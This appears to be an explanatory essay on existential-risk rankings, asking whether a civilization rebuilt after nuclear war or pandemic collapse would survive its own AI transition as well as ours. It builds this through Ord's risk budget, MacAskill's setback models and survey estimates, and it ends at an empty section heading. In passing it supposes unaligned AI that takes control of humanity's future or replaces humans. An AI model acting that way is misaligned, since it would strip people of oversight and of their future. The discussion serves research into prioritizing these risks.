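# Would a Civilization Rebuilt After Collapse Be as Well Placed as Ours?

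## Why recovery after a collapse matters to rankings of risk

Some global catastrophes would kill everyone, and others would leave people alive to rebuild. Suppose a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic kills most people on Earth. Power grids and supply chains fail, and the survivors go back to farming. Some centuries later, their descendants have regained roughly our level of technology and are approaching advanced AI. Would their prospects then be as good as ours are now?

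Researchers who compare threats to humanity often rank AI far above nuclear war and pandemics, partly because they expect people to survive the other two and rebuild. If a rebuilt civilization would reach our position with the same chances we have, a collapse would kill an enormous number of people and set humanity back a long time, but very little of the long-run future would be lost. If its chances would be worse than ours, these researchers rank disasters that leave survivors too low.

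A collapse is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or destroys industrial society, but leaves some people alive. Recovery means regaining roughly the technology that existed before the collapse, whatever the values or institutions of the people who regain it. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could be worth. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if billions of people were still alive.

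### Parfit's comparison

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave the discussion its standard example in 1984, at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, while he saw a much greater one between the two wars. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, retells the case and explains the reasoning. Nations fall in the first war and recovery takes centuries, but the second also ends all art and science, and humanity dies out early when it might have flourished for billions of years.

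Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. Participants agreed that human extinction needs to be prevented, but did not judge it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allows recovery.

Parfit's own ranking depends heavily on that recovery. He ranks a war that kills 99% of people as a lesser loss than one that kills everyone because the surviving 1% could still have nearly all of humanity's future. If their descendants rebuild and then die out from something that we would have survived, the 99% war also leads to extinction.

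The value of keeping humanity's future open depends on how long the danger of extinction lasts. Thorstad's paper has a simple model of this, in which every century has the same value and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each one. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%. So anyone who thinks the risk is high now can believe in Parfit's vast future only if they also think the risk will later fall a long way.

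Many people do believe this. They think humanity is in a time of perils, when a civilization can destroy itself and has not yet made itself secure. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets reaching this stage, with some surviving it and others perishing. Thorstad thinks the evidence for the later drop in risk is weak, and anyone who agrees should think there is less to lose in either of Parfit's wars. For those who accept the drop, nearly all the value comes after the time of perils, and a collapse can leave people with the perils still to get through. In recent rankings, the most dangerous part of this period is the AI transition, in which a civilization first builds AI that can outdo people at most work and either keeps it safe or fails to.

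### Ord's risk budget

A risk budget is a published list that divides total existential risk among its causes. The best-known one, in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), covers the following hundred years and puts the total at about 1 in 6. Ord gave 1 in 10 to unaligned AI (AI that does not pursue what its makers or users intend), 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 to nuclear war. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the nuclear risk had risen and that the picture for AI and pandemics was mixed. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were coarsely rounded and none of the risks had changed much.

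In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained how he reached his seemingly low figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He multiplied a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the century by a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, which gives 0.1%. He treated AI the same way, multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future.

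On Ord's estimates, AI is therefore a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Only a factor of ten comes from how likely each event is, and the other factor of ten comes from what he expects to happen afterwards. If he had thought that half of all full-scale nuclear wars would permanently end humanity's potential, his estimate for nuclear war would have been 1 in 40, not far below his estimate for engineered pandemics.

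Ord's reasons for the 2% mostly concern survival. Nuclear winter, the cooling caused by soot from burning cities, is the main known route to extinction, and Ord found it telling that the scientists who now work on it do not expect it to kill everyone. In New Zealand and southeastern Australia, the sea would moderate the cold and provide fish to eat. He said New Zealanders might not be able to get new microprocessors, but he found it hard to see why industrial society there would stop. In the 2024 talk he added that he knew of no solid account of how a war with current arsenals could permanently end civilization. The 2% is largely an allowance for effects that nobody has thought of, which seems reasonable given that the world had nuclear weapons for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter.

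The other 98% of full-scale wars, including some that kill billions, add nothing to Ord's estimate of existential risk from nuclear war. Ord knows that such an estimate leaves things out. He also discusses risk factors, which are conditions that raise other existential risks without being existential risks themselves, and he guessed that removing the threat of great-power war would cut total existential risk this century by about a tenth. That reduction is more than fifteen times his direct figure for nuclear war, but it covers only dangers within the same century. It would not include the case of a civilization that collapsed in 2060, rebuilt by 2500 and then lost control of its AI.

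Elsewhere in the 80,000 Hours interview, the interviewers asked Ord about a climate disaster that left less of the Earth habitable and so reduced humanity's chance of ever leaving the planet. Ord doubted that the chance would shrink by much, but he granted that an event that halved humanity's potential would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe. The same reasoning would apply to a collapse that people recover from, if it lowered the prospects of whoever came next.

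### The survivor argument

The case for ranking AI first on these grounds is older than Ord's book. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a 2015 post by Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, quotes a version by Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser argued that AI may be the most urgent existential risk partly because it is more likely to cause extinction, "as opposed to a merely billions dead catastrophe". He reasoned that people are clever and adaptable, so enough of them to preserve the species would survive nuclear war, superviruses, supervolcanoes and many asteroid impacts. Some would survive in bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine, but a machine superintelligence could search for them there.

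This is a good argument about extinction. Using it to rank threats to the long-run future also requires assuming that the people who come out of the bunkers, or their descendants, get back to something like the position they lost. Beckstead attributes the view that includes this assumption to parts of the effective altruism movement and to two research institutes, Muehlhauser's and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. On this view, humanity "would eventually recover", with its long-term prospects relatively unchanged.

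Beckstead rejects the view, though he too thinks recovery is "significantly more likely than not". For almost every threat except AI, he considers an event that kills hundreds of millions of people much more likely than one that kills everybody. Even a fairly small chance that the less deadly event ruins the long-run future can therefore make its expected damage as large as that of extinction. He judges the two totals roughly comparable, leaving AI aside as the most debatable case. He gives no figures for the individual steps, so this is a judgment about orders of magnitude.

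Others are more confident that technology would come back. The philosopher William MacAskill, who devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to collapse, puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technological level at well over 95%, even after a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people and leaves 8 million. A Happier World, a video channel that summarized the chapter, considers a milder case in which 99% die and 80 million remain, about as many people as lived in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, the survivors would have machines to take apart, libraries to read, and probably some engineers and chemists. The main worry in the summary is coal, because easily reached deposits are running out and a small population might need them to industrialize again.

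A rough calculation shows why confidence this high is not absurd. The 80,000 Hours interviewers use a natural extinction rate of 1 in 2,000 per century. If nothing else could stop the survivors, the risk of extinction before they recovered would be about 0.25% if recovery took five centuries and about 5% if it took ten thousand years. But survivors might also get stuck at a lower level of technology, and experts disagree about that risk. Ord is reassured that civilization arose independently more than five times, but his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replied that there has been only one industrial revolution. Beckstead asked historians and got opposite answers. David Christian thought some very general form of industrialization was bound to come once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thought it needed an unusual scientific culture that happened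 to develop in Europe, without which nobody would have built computers or nuclear reactors. Ord has met people who put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others who put it at 10%, and his book takes no position.

### Two assumptions in "they would recover"

Even if the optimists are right about all of this, they have shown only that technology would return. The survivor argument also depends on the rebuilt civilization being as well placed as ours, which could be false even if technology were certain to return. Beckstead says that if he were confident a disaster would merely "set back the clock" and let history replay essentially unchanged, he might agree that only something close to extinction could alter the long-run course of civilization. He sees little ground for that confidence, because nobody understands very well what caused the progress of the last few centuries, and no modern society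 has been through a disaster on this scale.

Most published work deals with the first assumption. Jehn (2024), a review of research on recovery times, discusses a study of population declines in early societies, in which most regions took 100 to 500 years to regain their former populations. The length of a decline is used as a proxy for the time a society takes to return to a higher level of organization. This is useful evidence about the speed of recovery, at least for early farming societies, but population figures don't show whether people were free or enslaved. MacAskill's 95% estimate is likewise about technology. Ord mentions in the interview that some people worry about a rebuilt industrial world having different values, but calls this concern "not one that I draw upon".

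Like Beckstead, Haydn Belfield is an exception. He wrote the chapter on recovery and existential risk in Centeno, Callahan, Larcey and colleagues' *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), most of whose twenty chapters are about how past societies fell or held together. Belfield gave the chapter's conclusion in a comment under the script of the A Happier World video: extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, and the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

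A rebuilt world could differ from ours in its politics and in other ways, and its people might have a better or worse chance of surviving the AI transition. In GiveWell's post, Beckstead expects misaligned superintelligence to be more likely if less careful scientists build it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. But he also reports the view that a setback to industry would give society more time to mature before AI arrives.

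They would also have to survive the other dangers before and during that transition. Excluding AI, Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of existential risk still leaves about 7% for this century alone, mostly from engineered pandemics and from dangers he groups as "other" or "unforeseen". The survivors' descendants would face many of these again. Beckstead suggests that a long stall in science could increase their exposure, because people can go on using dangerous technology they can no longer improve or defend against.

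Even if a rebuilt civilization survived all of these risks, its future might be worth less than ours would have been, or more. The two would be worth about the same if every surviving society converged on a near-best form. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, examines this idea and argues against treating likely futures as either extremely good or comparatively worthless. Without such convergence, a rebuilt civilization could avoid every existential catastrophe and still achieve, say, two-thirds of what ours would have.

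## How much of the future a recoverable collapse costs

We can use multiplication to calculate how much of the future would be lost in a collapse, given a number for the chance of recovery and for each way a rebuilt civilization could fall short of ours. The calculations below are this report's own simplification. No published model takes exactly this form, although parts of several fit within it.

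Let the value of our future be 1 if we get through the time of perils and 0 if we suffer an existential catastrophe. The zero is slightly too low if the catastrophe destroys most of the future's value but not all of it. R is the probability that technology recovers after a collapse. The probability of existential catastrophe is p₁ in our own passage through the time of perils (the first run) and p₂ in the rebuilt civilization's passage (the rerun). Finally, v is the value of the rebuilt civilization's future if it survives, divided by the value of ours if we survive.

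To simplify the calculation, the AI transition represents all the danger a civilization faces, so one that survives the transition faces no further danger.

### Collapse before and after the AI transition

Suppose a nuclear war destroys industrial society before the AI transition. Without the war, humanity would have survived the first run with probability 1 − p₁, so the expected future was worth 1 − p₁. With the war, technology first has to recover, which has probability R. The new civilization then has to survive the rerun, which has probability 1 − p₂, and its future is worth v if it does. Multiplying these gives R × v × (1 − p₂), and dividing by what people had before the war gives the share of the expected future that they keep:

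share kept = R × v × (1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁)

Suppose instead that the war comes after the transition. People have built advanced AI and kept it safe, and the war then destroys the machines, the industry and the skills behind it. Just before the war the expected future was worth the full 1, because the danger was over. Afterwards it is worth R × v × (1 − p₂), because the survivors' descendants must again face a danger that their ancestors had already survived:

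share kept = R × v × (1 − p₂)

A collapse leaves survivors in the same position whether it happens before or after the transition, but the value of the future they had before it differs. Before the transition, humanity still has a probability p₁ of losing its future. After the transition that risk is gone, so the future is more valuable and a collapse takes a larger share of it.

Facing AI "again" therefore adds a second risk only if the first transition was already over. Otherwise, the rebuilt civilization's attempt replaces ours, and humanity still goes through the transition once. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are both 50%, technology is certain to recover, and v is 1. A collapse before the transition then leaves the expected value of the long-run future unchanged, even though AI is extremely dangerous, because we already faced the same 50% risk. A collapse after the transition halves that value.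 A collapse before the transition does lasting damage only if p₂ is higher than p₁, or if v or R is below 1.

If p₂ is lower than p₁, a collapse before the transition can improve the long-run outlook. With R at 0.95, v at 1, p₁ at 50% and p₂ at 40%, the expected future would be 14% better than without the collapse. This is no reason to welcome a nuclear war, because the calculation leaves out everyone who would die in it, and nobody knows p₂ well enough to rely on a difference of this size. But people who think our own attempt at AI will probably fail need an argument about p₂ before they can conclude that a collapse would make the far future worse.

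### Two worked cases

This example sets R at 0.95, a cautious version of MacAskill's "well over 95%", and v at 1. Both runs carry a 10% risk, which is Ord's figure for AI. A collapse before the transition then leaves 0.95 × 0.9 / 0.9, or 95%, of the expected future. The 5% loss is the chance that technology never comes back. A collapse after the transition leaves 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, a loss of 14.5%.

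If the rebuilt civilization's prospects are somewhat worse, with a 20% risk in the rerun and a v of 0.8, it would still probably survive and then achieve four-fifths of what we would have. But because these factors multiply, a collapse before the transition would lose about 32% of the future's expected value, and a collapse after it would lose about 39%.

These shares can be converted into entries for a risk budget. The entries below use the 5% in Ord's sum for nuclear war as the chance of a nuclear collapse and replace his 2% with the share lost.

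| Prospects of the rebuilt civilization | Timing of the collapse | Share of expected future lost | Budget entry for a 5% chance of collapse | Compared with Ord's 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to ours (p₁ = p₂ = 10%, v = 1) | Before the transition | 5% | 0.25% | 2.5 times |
| Equal to ours | After the transition | 14.5% | about 0.7% | 7 times |
| Worse than ours (p₁ = 10%, p₂ = 20%, v = 0.8) | Before the transition | about 32% | about 1.6% | 16 times |
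| Worse than ours | After the transition | about 39% | about 2.0% | 20 times |

The lowest entry exceeds Ord's figure only because an R of 0.95 means a 5% chance of failing to recover, while he assumes 2%. With an R of 0.98, it would be exactly 0.1%. The formula therefore gives Ord's figure if the war comes before the AI transition and the survivors' descendants have the same prospects as we do. He didn't derive it this way, but anyone who uses his 0.1% to rank threats is accepting those conditions.

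Using the entries for worse prospects, the figure for nuclear war would rise from a hundredth of Ord's estimate for AI to between a sixth and a fifth of it. AI would still rank first, but nuclear war would no longer seem negligible by comparison.

Ord's 5% covers the whole century, so the full 5% can't be counted both before the transition and after it. If it were split evenly, the entry would be about 0.5% with equal prospects and 1.8% with worse ones. The part after the transition would be slightly smaller, because it counts only if humanity survives the transition. Ord's entry is also a probability of losing nearly everything, while the 1.6% and 2.0% include futures in which humanity survives but gets less.

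*Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that separates these two kinds of loss. MacAskill and Assadi compare an action with a baseline in which someone merely wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe happens. The action changes expected value by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

where x marks the action and b the baseline. MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the existential impact and the second the trajectory impact. In one of their examples, governments consider forming a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make the whole future 5% worse through authoritarian control and lost diversity. The existential impact is a gain of one point, the trajectory impact is a loss of five, and the world is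 better off without the new government.

The formula applies to disasters as well as actions. In the case with worse prospects, a collapse before the transition lowers P from 0.9 to 0.76 and K from 1 to 0.8. The 0.76 is the chance of both recovering and surviving the rerun. The existential part of the loss is 0.14 and the trajectory part is 0.152, so anyone who asks only whether humanity would survive misses slightly more than half of the loss. If the collapse comes after the transition, the existential part grows to 0.24 and the trajectory part stays the same.

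### Sisyphus risk

In December 2025 MacAskill set out a model of collapse after the transition. He called the extra danger Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder uphill. He considers setbacks that return civilization to the technology of at least a hundred years earlier, and he writes q for the probability of such a setback once humanity has survived the first AI transition. If both runs carry the same risk p, the total probability of existential catastrophe is

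p + (1 − p) × q × p

The first p is the risk in the first run. The rest is the probability that humanity survives the first run, suffers a setback, and then fails in the rerun. If p is small, the total is close to p × (1 + q), so a 10% chance of a setback raises existential risk by nearly a tenth of its original value.

MacAskill applies this to Ord's total of 1 in 6, or about 17%, with q at 10%. The extra risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which brings the total to 18.4%. He calls this a relative increase of about 10%, but it is closer to 8%, because the setback matters only in the 83% of cases where humanity survived the first run.

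An extra 1.4 points on 17 is modest, but the change is proportionally much larger for some individual causes. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the transition causes a setback, and a 10% risk in the rerun. Together these add 0.5 points to Ord's 0.1%, which makes nuclear war six times as important as its direct risk alone. For pandemics he supposes a 10% chance of a setback and the same 10% risk in the rerun, which adds one point to Ord's 3.3%, an increase of less than a third. The correction matters most for disasters that are quite likely to happen and very unlikely to kill everyone.

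In the terms used earlier, this is a collapse after the transition with R and v both equal to 1. The share lost is then p₂, and 5% × 10% gives MacAskill's 0.5%. Allowing for a 5% chance that technology never recovers raises the result to the 0.7% in the table.

Ord's 5% is the chance of a full-scale war at any time in the century, while MacAskill's 5% covers only wars that come after the AI transition and set civilization back. If Ord's figure is right and half of the danger comes before the transition, only 2.5% is left for the period in which Sisyphus risk exists, and the addition falls to 0.25 percentage points. The size of q depends on whether a world that already has safe advanced AI could still collapse like this.

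### Repeated collapses

A rebuilt civilization could collapse in its turn. To allow for this, MacAskill lets E stand for the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, however many runs it takes. A run ends in catastrophe with probability p. With probability (1 − p)q it ends in a setback, which returns people to the start, where the probability of eventual catastrophe is again E. That gives E = p + (1 − p)q × E, and solving for E gives

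E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With Ord's 17% and a q of 10%, E is about 18.5%, only a tenth of a point more than with a single setback. Second and third collapses add little here because the chance of two 10% events in a row is only 1%, but they matter a great deal when q is high. With p at 10% and q at 50%, humanity goes through about 1.8 runs on average and E is 18%, nearly double the risk of a single run. As q approaches 100%, so does E, even if each run is fairly safe, because civilization keeps restarting until a run ends in existential catastrophe.

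The same equation shows when preventing setbacks is better than making each run safer. Cutting q by one percentage point does more good than cutting p by one only if p(1 − p) is greater than 1 − q. This means q must be above 91% if p is 10%, above 84% if p is 20%, and above 75% if p is 50%. At more ordinary values, cutting p does far more good. With both at 10%, cutting p by one point does as much good as cutting q by ten. This is because a safer run helps every time humanity goes through one, while preventing a setback helps only when the rerun would have failed.

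Comparing equal cuts leaves out how hard each cut is to make. MacAskill also works out when lowering q by one percentage point is worth at least a tenth as much as lowering p by one point. Once p is above about 11%, this holds for any q greater than zero. So if a government could lower the chance of a civilization-ending war for a tenth of what it would cost to lower the risk from AI by the same amount, it should work on preventing the war first.

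The comparison also depends on his assumption that the rebuilt civilization would be as safe and as valuable as ours. In the table's case with worse prospects, a setback destroys 39% of the future rather than 10%. In that case, if at most one setback can occur and p₁ and q stay at 10%, lowering p₁ by one percentage point is worth less than lowering q by three. Most of the practical disagreement about whether to work on collapse or on AI could stem from different estimates of p₂ and v.

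Arepo modelled repeated collapses before MacAskill did. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (2023) revises a model in which civilization moves between states such as preindustrial, industrial and time of perils, with a fixed probability for each move. The revision separates the current time of perils, which civilization can't return to, from all later ones, so that users can give the later ones different odds. If the risk is 10% in the first run and 20% in every later run, and q stays at 10% throughout, the eventual risk is about 12%, compared with 11% if the risk is 10% in every run.

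### What these equations take for granted

In his basic equations, MacAskill assumes that survivors always recover and that a successful rerun is as valuable as a successful first run. In an appendix, he discusses cases where the second assumption fails or the two runs carry different risks. The repeated version also assumes that q is the same each time, although a civilization on its third attempt might have fewer easily accessible resources left, or might have learned from the ruins.

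All of these calculations, including the two worked cases, assume that the runs are independent, so humanity's success in the first run does not change its chances in the second. That assumption would be wrong if safe AI turned out to be easy for any civilization that tried.

The size of the expected future also depends on the danger ending once a civilization gets through it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) models a dangerous period of N centuries, with a risk of r in each, followed by a permanently lower risk. Humanity reaches the safe period with probability (1 − r)^N. If r is 20%, that probability is 80% when the danger lasts one century and 33% when it lasts five. A vast expected future therefore requires a short dangerous period as well as a low risk afterward.

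If Thorstad is right to doubt that the risk will ever fall that far, the difference between the two timings largely disappears. Suppose the risk stays at 20% a century whatever people do about AI. The future is then worth about four centuries both before and after the transition, so there is no gain in safety for a collapse to undo. The formula would still give a share, but the future it applies to would be fairly small.

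His model also shows how p₂ could rise just because a rebuilt civilization is slower, without anyone becoming more careless. If it faces a 10% risk in each century and needs two centuries to get through where we need one, it has a 19% chance of failing, which is almost the 20% in the case with worse prospects.

### Beckstead's judgement and Shulman's reply

Beckstead made his comparison without equations, ten years before MacAskill's model. In his GiveWell post, he calls disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people level 1 events and extinction events level 2. Leaving AI aside, he thinks the total risk from level 1 events is "at least in the same ballpark" as the total from level 2 events.

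By the loss formula, if a collapse destroys 5% of the future, collapses have to be twenty times as likely as extinction events to do as much expected damage. If it destroys 39%, they have to be only about two and a half times as likely. Neither ratio seems far-fetched for nuclear war or pandemics, so Beckstead's judgement looks reasonable for disasters as bad as a collapse, even if the survivors' descendants would have roughly our prospects.

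But his level 1 covers much more than that. A pandemic that killed 400 million people would kill about 5% of the world's population and might not cause industrial society to collapse anywhere. Beckstead thinks such an event could still do lasting harm, such as by weakening open societies relative to authoritarian ones. But if it reduced the value of the future by only a thousandth, it would have to be a thousand times as likely as extinction to cause the same expected loss. His claim is therefore easier to accept for the worst level 1 events than for typical ones.

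Carl Shulman, who had reviewed a draft, agreed in the comments with the judgement about total risk. He distinguished this from marginal impact, which is how much of the risk one more dollar or researcher would remove. Shulman argued that most institutions give extinction no extra weight for its long-run importance. There was almost no scientific literature on nuclear winter, for example, or on the most extreme climate scenarios. The best neglected opportunities might therefore be in the part of each risk that could kill everyone, even if the totals were equal.

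Beckstead replied that he had been writing about importance, and that the two levels seemed about equally neglected. He said hardly anyone was working on the risk of losing control of advanced AI or the risk of governments using it for oppression. Engineered pandemics that might kill hundreds of millions got much less attention than natural ones, as did those that might kill everyone. He granted that nuclear winter got little discussion compared with the rest of nuclear policy. He thought Shulman's point applied best to shelters that could help humanity recover from a near-extinction, but his own earlier research had found limited room for more work on them. Shulman called these good points and agreed that neglect was only one factor among several.

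Shulman's distinction still holds, even if his example doesn't. A larger entry for nuclear war in a risk budget would show that a nuclear collapse destroys more of the future than people thought, but not that the next million dollars should go to preventing one.

Shulman also made a point about AI that bears on the zero in the loss formula. He thinks an AI catastrophe is considerably more likely to cause human extinction than to end technological civilization, because the AI systems could carry on a civilization of their own. The loss would come from that civilization being worth much less than the one it replaced, or from it also failing to survive. If it were worth something, the loss from a failed rerun would be a little smaller than these sums imply.

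### Estimates of the total loss

Nobody can observe R, p₂ or v, but some researchers have asked people directly how much of the long-term future a disaster would destroy. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, did this for full-scale nuclear war. They wanted to compare spending on AI safety with spending on foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Their first version covered only the chance that civilization would collapse and never recover. They switched to asking about the total loss after realizing that a catastrophe could damage the long-term future in other ways, such as by giving people worse values that advanced AI then makes permanent.

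The researchers surveyed for the paper put the loss from full-scale nuclear war at 42% on average. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, supplied his own inputs for a second version of the model, which gave an average of 7%. The paper also cites a 30% estimate from 80,000 Hours. Multiplying these by Ord's 5% chance of war gives budget entries of 2.1%, 0.35% and 1.5%.

The 42% figure warrants a lot of caution. Eight of the 32 researchers surveyed replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the organization that ran the survey and promotes these foods. Denkenberger and his co-authors acknowledge that such respondents would tend to overstate the harm. The survey also asked for the "reduction in potential", wording that presupposes a negative effect. The survey version of the model runs from a 1% loss at the 5th percentile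 to 90% at the 95th, so its average reflects very little agreement.

The surveyed researchers and Sandberg disagreed much more about milder disasters. For a 10% shortfall in the world's food, the survey average was a 13% loss of the long-term future, and Sandberg's estimate was 0.03%. The surveyed researchers apparently thought such a shortfall could do almost a third as much lasting damage as a full-scale nuclear war, perhaps by setting off a war, while Sandberg thought it would do less than a two-hundredth as much. This disagreement matters for Beckstead's claim about level 1 events, because mild disasters are far more common than severe ones. Preparing for mild disasters was about as valuable for the far future as preparing for nuclear war on the survey's numbers, but about a hundred times less valuable on Sandberg's. Sandberg's pattern of estimates seems more believable, since there are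 few ways a shortfall that leaves every government and university in place could change the next million years.

A companion paper, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), deals with disasters that stop electricity and industry without blocking the sun, such as an extreme solar storm. The researchers polled an audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco after a presentation on the subject. The average estimate of the loss from a global failure of industry was 16%, compared with 7% using Sandberg's inputs. But the audience chose from ranges, and half picked the highest, 10% to 100%. The researchers recorded each of those answers as 30%, so the true average could have been anywhere from about 5% to 55%.

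Denkenberger and colleagues also mention a reason the loss might be smaller after a true collapse than after a lesser disaster. If advanced AI arrived soon after the disaster, it could make permanent any bad values that had spread since. Losing industry in a true collapse would delay AI considerably, so those values might die out before it arrived.

Their estimates all cover only the period before the AI transition. In the 2022 paper, advanced AI either destroys humanity or provides far better technology for withstanding a food crisis, so special foods have no further use after that point. MacAskill's model begins where their estimates end, so the 42% excludes the risk of having to survive AI a second time. With R at 0.95 and p₁ at 10%, a collapse before the transition would reduce the future's value by that much if the rebuilt civilization faced something like a 20% risk in the rerun and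 had a future worth 70% of ours.

A budget entry depends as much on the chance of war as on the loss that follows. Sandberg expects a much smaller loss than the people surveyed, but he puts the chance of full-scale war between the United States and Russia at about 0.5% a year on average. At that rate, the chance of war over a hundred years would be 39%, nearly eight times Ord's figure. Even with a loss of only 7%, the entry for nuclear war would then be about 2.8%, higher than any in the table.

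## Whether a rebuilt civilization would go through the AI transition again

All of these calculations assume that the survivors' descendants would go through their own AI transition. If they regained industry but never built advanced AI, they would avoid the largest risk in Ord's estimates. Whether they would build it depends partly on how far AI had advanced before the collapse, because survivors who had used capable AI would know much more about it than those who had only read speculation.

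### Collapse before advanced AI

Suppose a nuclear war in the 1980s had destroyed industrial society. The survivors would have had some computers and plenty of theories about intelligent machines, but no proof that anyone could build one. If their descendants had factories and power stations again some centuries later, would they develop AI?

One reason to think a rebuilt civilization would go through the AI transition again is that separate societies tend to arrive at the same technologies. In GiveWell's post, David Christian points out that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific developed almost independently for most of the human past. He thinks these four "world zones" developed at different speeds along similar lines, though he warned Beckstead that other historians might dispute this. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on the order in which inventions appear,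 relies on the same comparison between continents and on the many cases of people making the same invention independently. Mechanize, an AI start-up, goes further and holds that this order is fixed in advance. Its main recent example, quoted in a Cosmos Institute essay that disagrees, is that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020 and the model followed within two years.

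The comparison between continents covers only the early part of the path. Mechanize cites the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had intensive farming, monumental buildings and states run by officials after 10,000 years of separation. But neither had industry, and no region outside Afro-Eurasia developed it before contact ended its isolation. *No True Scotland*, an essay on which past societies count as evidence about technology, raises another problem. If people call a society a civilization only when it has the familiar technologies, the finding that all civilizations converge on them is circular. Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, became a complex and dominant society without writing.

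The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, objects to the argument from independent inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents within hours of each other, so the telephone did not depend on either man alone. But both relied on the same knowledge of electricity, and the coincidence is not evidence that people were bound to acquire that knowledge. Mokyr thinks other cultures would never have developed the light bulb if the West had not discovered electricity. On his account, people first have to understand some regularity of nature, then someone has to turn that understanding into a working technique, and then a society has to adopt it, and any of these steps can fail. People sometimes find a technique by accident, without understanding why it works, but they soon run out of ways to improve it.

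Mokyr's argument seems stronger as history than the case for convergence. But it is weaker when applied to a collapse, because he imagines a world in which the West never existed. Survivors would inherit from the West at least some of the knowledge he considers indispensable.

The philosopher Karim Jebari (2019), in *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, was less sure that this would be enough. In his talk he noted that many societies independently developed farming but only one independently industrialized, although China and Bengal seem to have had most of the usual conditions for it. He took this as a sign that industrialization was partly luck. MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a post about the talk, suggests another explanation that is also compatible with a single industrial revolution. Farming spread slowly enough for several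 regions to start separately, while industry reached other societies within decades, before they could develop it themselves. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez makes the same point and adds that some economic historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing.

Rodriguez still tried to estimate how long a second industrial revolution would take. She guessed that if history started over, farming societies would need about 10,000 years to industrialize, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. She then allowed for what survivors would inherit, including the contents of perhaps 80,000 libraries in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. This lowered her more optimistic estimate to between 100 and 3,700 years. She has warned that parts of this unfinished work are probably wrong, and a reliable average can't be calculated from a single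 industrial revolution.

The direction of her adjustment is easier to defend than its size. David Manheim, replying to MichaelA, thinks earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress was possible. Survivors would know that billions of people once had flying machines and instant communication. Europeans lived beside the Pantheon for centuries without relearning how the Romans built with concrete, so ruins alone might not teach survivors much, and Rodriguez puts more trust in books.

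The most general argument that a rebuilt industrial society would go on to develop AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. If one generation neglects a line of research, later ones find it easier because their instruments and general understanding have improved, until even a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop it but never did. Capable AI exists today, so the first exception looks unlikely to stop a rebuilt society, and the second would require that society to abstain from developing AI.

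The conjecture has no timeline, and Bostrom allows that a second history might have no industrial revolution, only a slow trickle of invention. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a recovery also need not recreate present institutions and technologies, so a rebuilt society's AI might have little in common with a language model trained on internet text.

The economist Matt Clancy takes a middle position in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* Existing technologies can be combined in so many ways that small differences would probably lead to different histories. But only a few combinations may be useful, and inventors can probably discover the same regularities of nature by many paths. AI that can do most work would be useful in almost any economy, so it seems to be one of the technologies that civilizations with different histories would be most likely to develop.

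*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology, and only secondarily about facts. That seems fair for the question of whether our own path to AI was inevitable. But someone who agrees with Mokyr about the past could still expect a rebuilt civilization to go through the AI transition again, because the survivors would not be starting from nothing.

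### Why AI could come earlier the second time

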